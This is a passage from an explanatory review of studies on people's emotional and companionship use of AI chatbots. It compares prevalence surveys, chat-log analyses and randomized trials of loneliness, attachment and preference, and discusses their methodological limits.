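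Counting conversations gives yet another figure, since a long conversation about a breakup counts the same as a request for a recipe. The figure also depends on the period a survey asks about. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. In the past year, 33% had done so, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of the 33% used a general-purpose chatbot. The participants had all joined a month-long study of AI, so they may be keener on it than other adults, but the yearly, weekly and daily figures come from the same people answering about the same activity.

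OpenAI has also published a figure based on users instead of messages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 1.2 million of more than 800 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

| What the figure counts | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who use chatbots for emotional support | Pew | 10% |
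| US chatbot users who do so | Pew | 20% |
| UK adults who used AI for company or support in the past year | Kirk and colleagues | 33% |
| UK adults who do so daily | Kirk and colleagues | 4% |
| Claude conversations that are affective | Anthropic | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | UNU | 1.9% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened attachment | Platformer | 0.15% |

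The figures in the table measure different things, so they conflict less than they appear to. The last row includes only people whose messages suggest strong attachment, and many people who seek support from a chatbot would not meet that test.

Affective conversations made up 2.9% of Claude conversations, and 16% of users in Anthropic's interviews mentioned emotional support as a benefit. If those users had all of the affective conversations and chatted as often as other users, about 18% of their conversations were affective (0.029 / 0.16). That share is believable, so the two figures are roughly compatible, though the interviews took place months later and only with volunteers.

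### Survey answers joined to chat logs

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, could compare what people said with what they did because OpenAI linked survey answers to accounts. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared a random group of users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to it aloud, with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In November 2024, 4,076 people in the two groups answered a short pop-up survey.

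The researchers then ran 25 automatic classifiers on the conversations, each using a language model to answer a question such as whether the user was seeking support or whether ChatGPT had used a pet name. Among some 6,000 heavy voice users who mostly spoke English, most users triggered most classifiers rarely or almost never, often in under 1% of their conversations. The top tenth of users showed these emotional signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The second of the two illustrative cases above therefore describes heavy voice users better, but voice users are not typical. In a separate comparison, most classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones, so Anthropic's study of text may have missed some of the most emotional uses.

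Phang and colleagues compared survey answers with chats for about 400 power users who had enough conversations in English. Those who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" expressed more affection in their chats, sought support more often and more often spoke of ChatGPT as if it were human. This is good evidence that answers about friendship correspond to differences in how people use a chatbot. It doesn't show how many people have such a friendship, and the Elon survey's figure ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the question.

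Survey answers showed the differences between the two groups less clearly. Power users triggered some classifiers more than twice as often as the random group, but their average answers differed only slightly. The random users even reported a little more casual conversation. People may judge their own use against what feels normal to them, so a heavy user and a light user can both "agree" with a statement while behaving very differently. The people who answered may also have been unusual, because the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

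The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less frequent, but a small group showed more of them over time. The logs could not show what caused the increase. A person might confide in ChatGPT more because of how it talks to them, or because they have just lost their job.

### What happened when researchers assigned people a chatbot

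Trials deal with this problem by randomly assigning people to different kinds of use. In the second half of the OpenAI and MIT project, researchers gave people ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (typing, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or no set topic). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning signs that use was getting out of control. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

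Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on these outcomes. The trial could have missed a small one. With about 327 people in each of the typing and voice groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/327) = 0.22 standard deviations

and a lower chance for anything smaller, though adjusting for people's starting scores would have helped somewhat.

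The companion paper by Phang and colleagues gives a different impression because it reports that people assigned to a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, after controlling for how long people used ChatGPT. That adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. If the engaging voice kept people talking longer, comparing people with equal minutes would match ordinary voice users with unusually keen typists, who may differ from them in loneliness for reasons unrelated to the voice. It is safer to compare the groups as assigned, without adjusting for time.

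On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT most did worse. They socialised less by the end and became more dependent on it, and longer use went with more loneliness. But participants chose how long to continue beyond the five minutes, so loneliness may have led to more use as well as the other way round.

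Attitudes also predicted worse outcomes. Fang and colleagues found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot more or were more drawn to it socially. Sun and colleagues had found that trust was the best predictor of wanting to use an AI companion, although they mostly asked about privacy. Trust may therefore go with both willingness to use a chatbot and using it too much, but neither study shows that trust is the cause. People who were lonelier at the start showed more signs of emotion in their conversations with ChatGPT. Those with high early dependence scores improved more with the engaging voice than with typing, but the researchers took these scores after a week of use, so they don't measure what people were like before they had the chatbot.

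Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend", or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. The researchers had expected the chatbot to help about as much as texting another student.

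Another study from the same laboratory, which 404 Media describes, followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that those who reported more chatbot use were lonelier. If chatbots made people much lonelier within days, the students with the AI friend would probably have done worse than those with a journal, and they did not. Two weeks may be too short to tell, but given the trial result, it is still possible that the two are linked because lonely people use chatbots more.

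Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of these trials. They altered an open language model, Llama 3.1, with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to a type of behaviour. Adding the vector made the model more "relationship-seeking", so that it joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived through things and told the user about itself. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The trial used five versions, with the vector's strength ranging from −1 to +1. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

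| Trial | What chance decided | People | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 183 | 3 weeks | No overall difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | Nine ways of using ChatGPT | 981 | 4 weeks | No significant differences |
| UBC News | A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal | 296 | 2 weeks | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
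| Kirk and colleagues | Five degrees of relationship-seeking, and one conversation or a month of them | 3,534 | 4 weeks | No discernible benefit to psychosocial health |

None of these trials found the lasting benefit that Replika's regular users describe. But most participants had not gone looking for company, and might have had less to gain than a widower who downloads Replika. Shi's study of emotional support from AI, mentioned earlier, found the AI support better only when people had chosen it. The trials are therefore better evidence about the effects of giving chatbots to people in general than about their effects on people who seek them out.

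### Liking a chatbot and wanting to go back to it

A stated preference is what people say they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. Logs of actual use may not settle disagreements between the two, because people's enjoyment and their desire for more can move in opposite directions, as they did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation. By the twentieth, the gap was only about 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so over 19 further sessions

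change in the gap: 19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.8 points

A little over half of the change came from people coming to like the formal chatbot more. Asking them to choose after one conversation would have overestimated how much they would prefer the friendly version a month later. Developers face the same problem when they train models on people's ratings of single replies or short chats.

Meanwhile, people grew more attached. Each week Kirk and colleagues asked how sad people felt when the conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster with them over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People with these versions also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, even though they were enjoying the conversations less. The feeling of being understood averaged 10 points higher with these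 versions but declined over the weeks. The effects are modest, and most people in the trial were far from a harmful dependence.

People's stated intention to return to an AI companion can grow even as they find the conversations less satisfying. That intention is therefore weak evidence that the companion is good for them, although researchers who rely on the technology acceptance model often treat a strong intention to use a product as a success. Time spent in an app is also weak evidence of benefit.

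People may also misjudge in advance what they will like. Someone could easily object to simulated emotion on a questionnaire and then enjoy talking to a chatbot that simulates it. In the questionnaire by Hernandez and colleagues, only 35% of technology workers on average wanted an agent to simulate emotion. The relationship-seeking versions of Llama did simulate emotion, and people liked them 5 points more than the cold versions, although the most extreme version put them off. However, the two studies involved different groups of people, and the relationship-seeking versions also joked and talked about themselves, so people may have liked something other than the simulated emotion.

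Judgements of usefulness were more stable. People rated the warm and cold versions as almost equally helpful, 0.2 points apart, and this comparison did not change over time. A survey that asks whether a chatbot gives useful answers may therefore predict users' later opinions better than one that asks how engaging it is. Emotional topics were an exception. People who discussed them found the chatbot less helpful over time than those who discussed politics, but relied on it more, and the gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of that gap is to be expected, because the measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, and a debate about government policy gives people little to act on.

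The timing of a question about what users want from an AI companion seems to matter as much as its wording. Most of the surveys described earlier questioned people once, at whatever stage of use they had reached. It would be better for researchers to question the same people after their first few conversations and again some months later, including those who had stopped using the companion. They should ask separately whether people enjoy the conversations, whether they feel a pull to return, and whether their lives are going better. With participants' permission, researchers could then compare the answers with chat logs, as OpenAI did for some 400 users.
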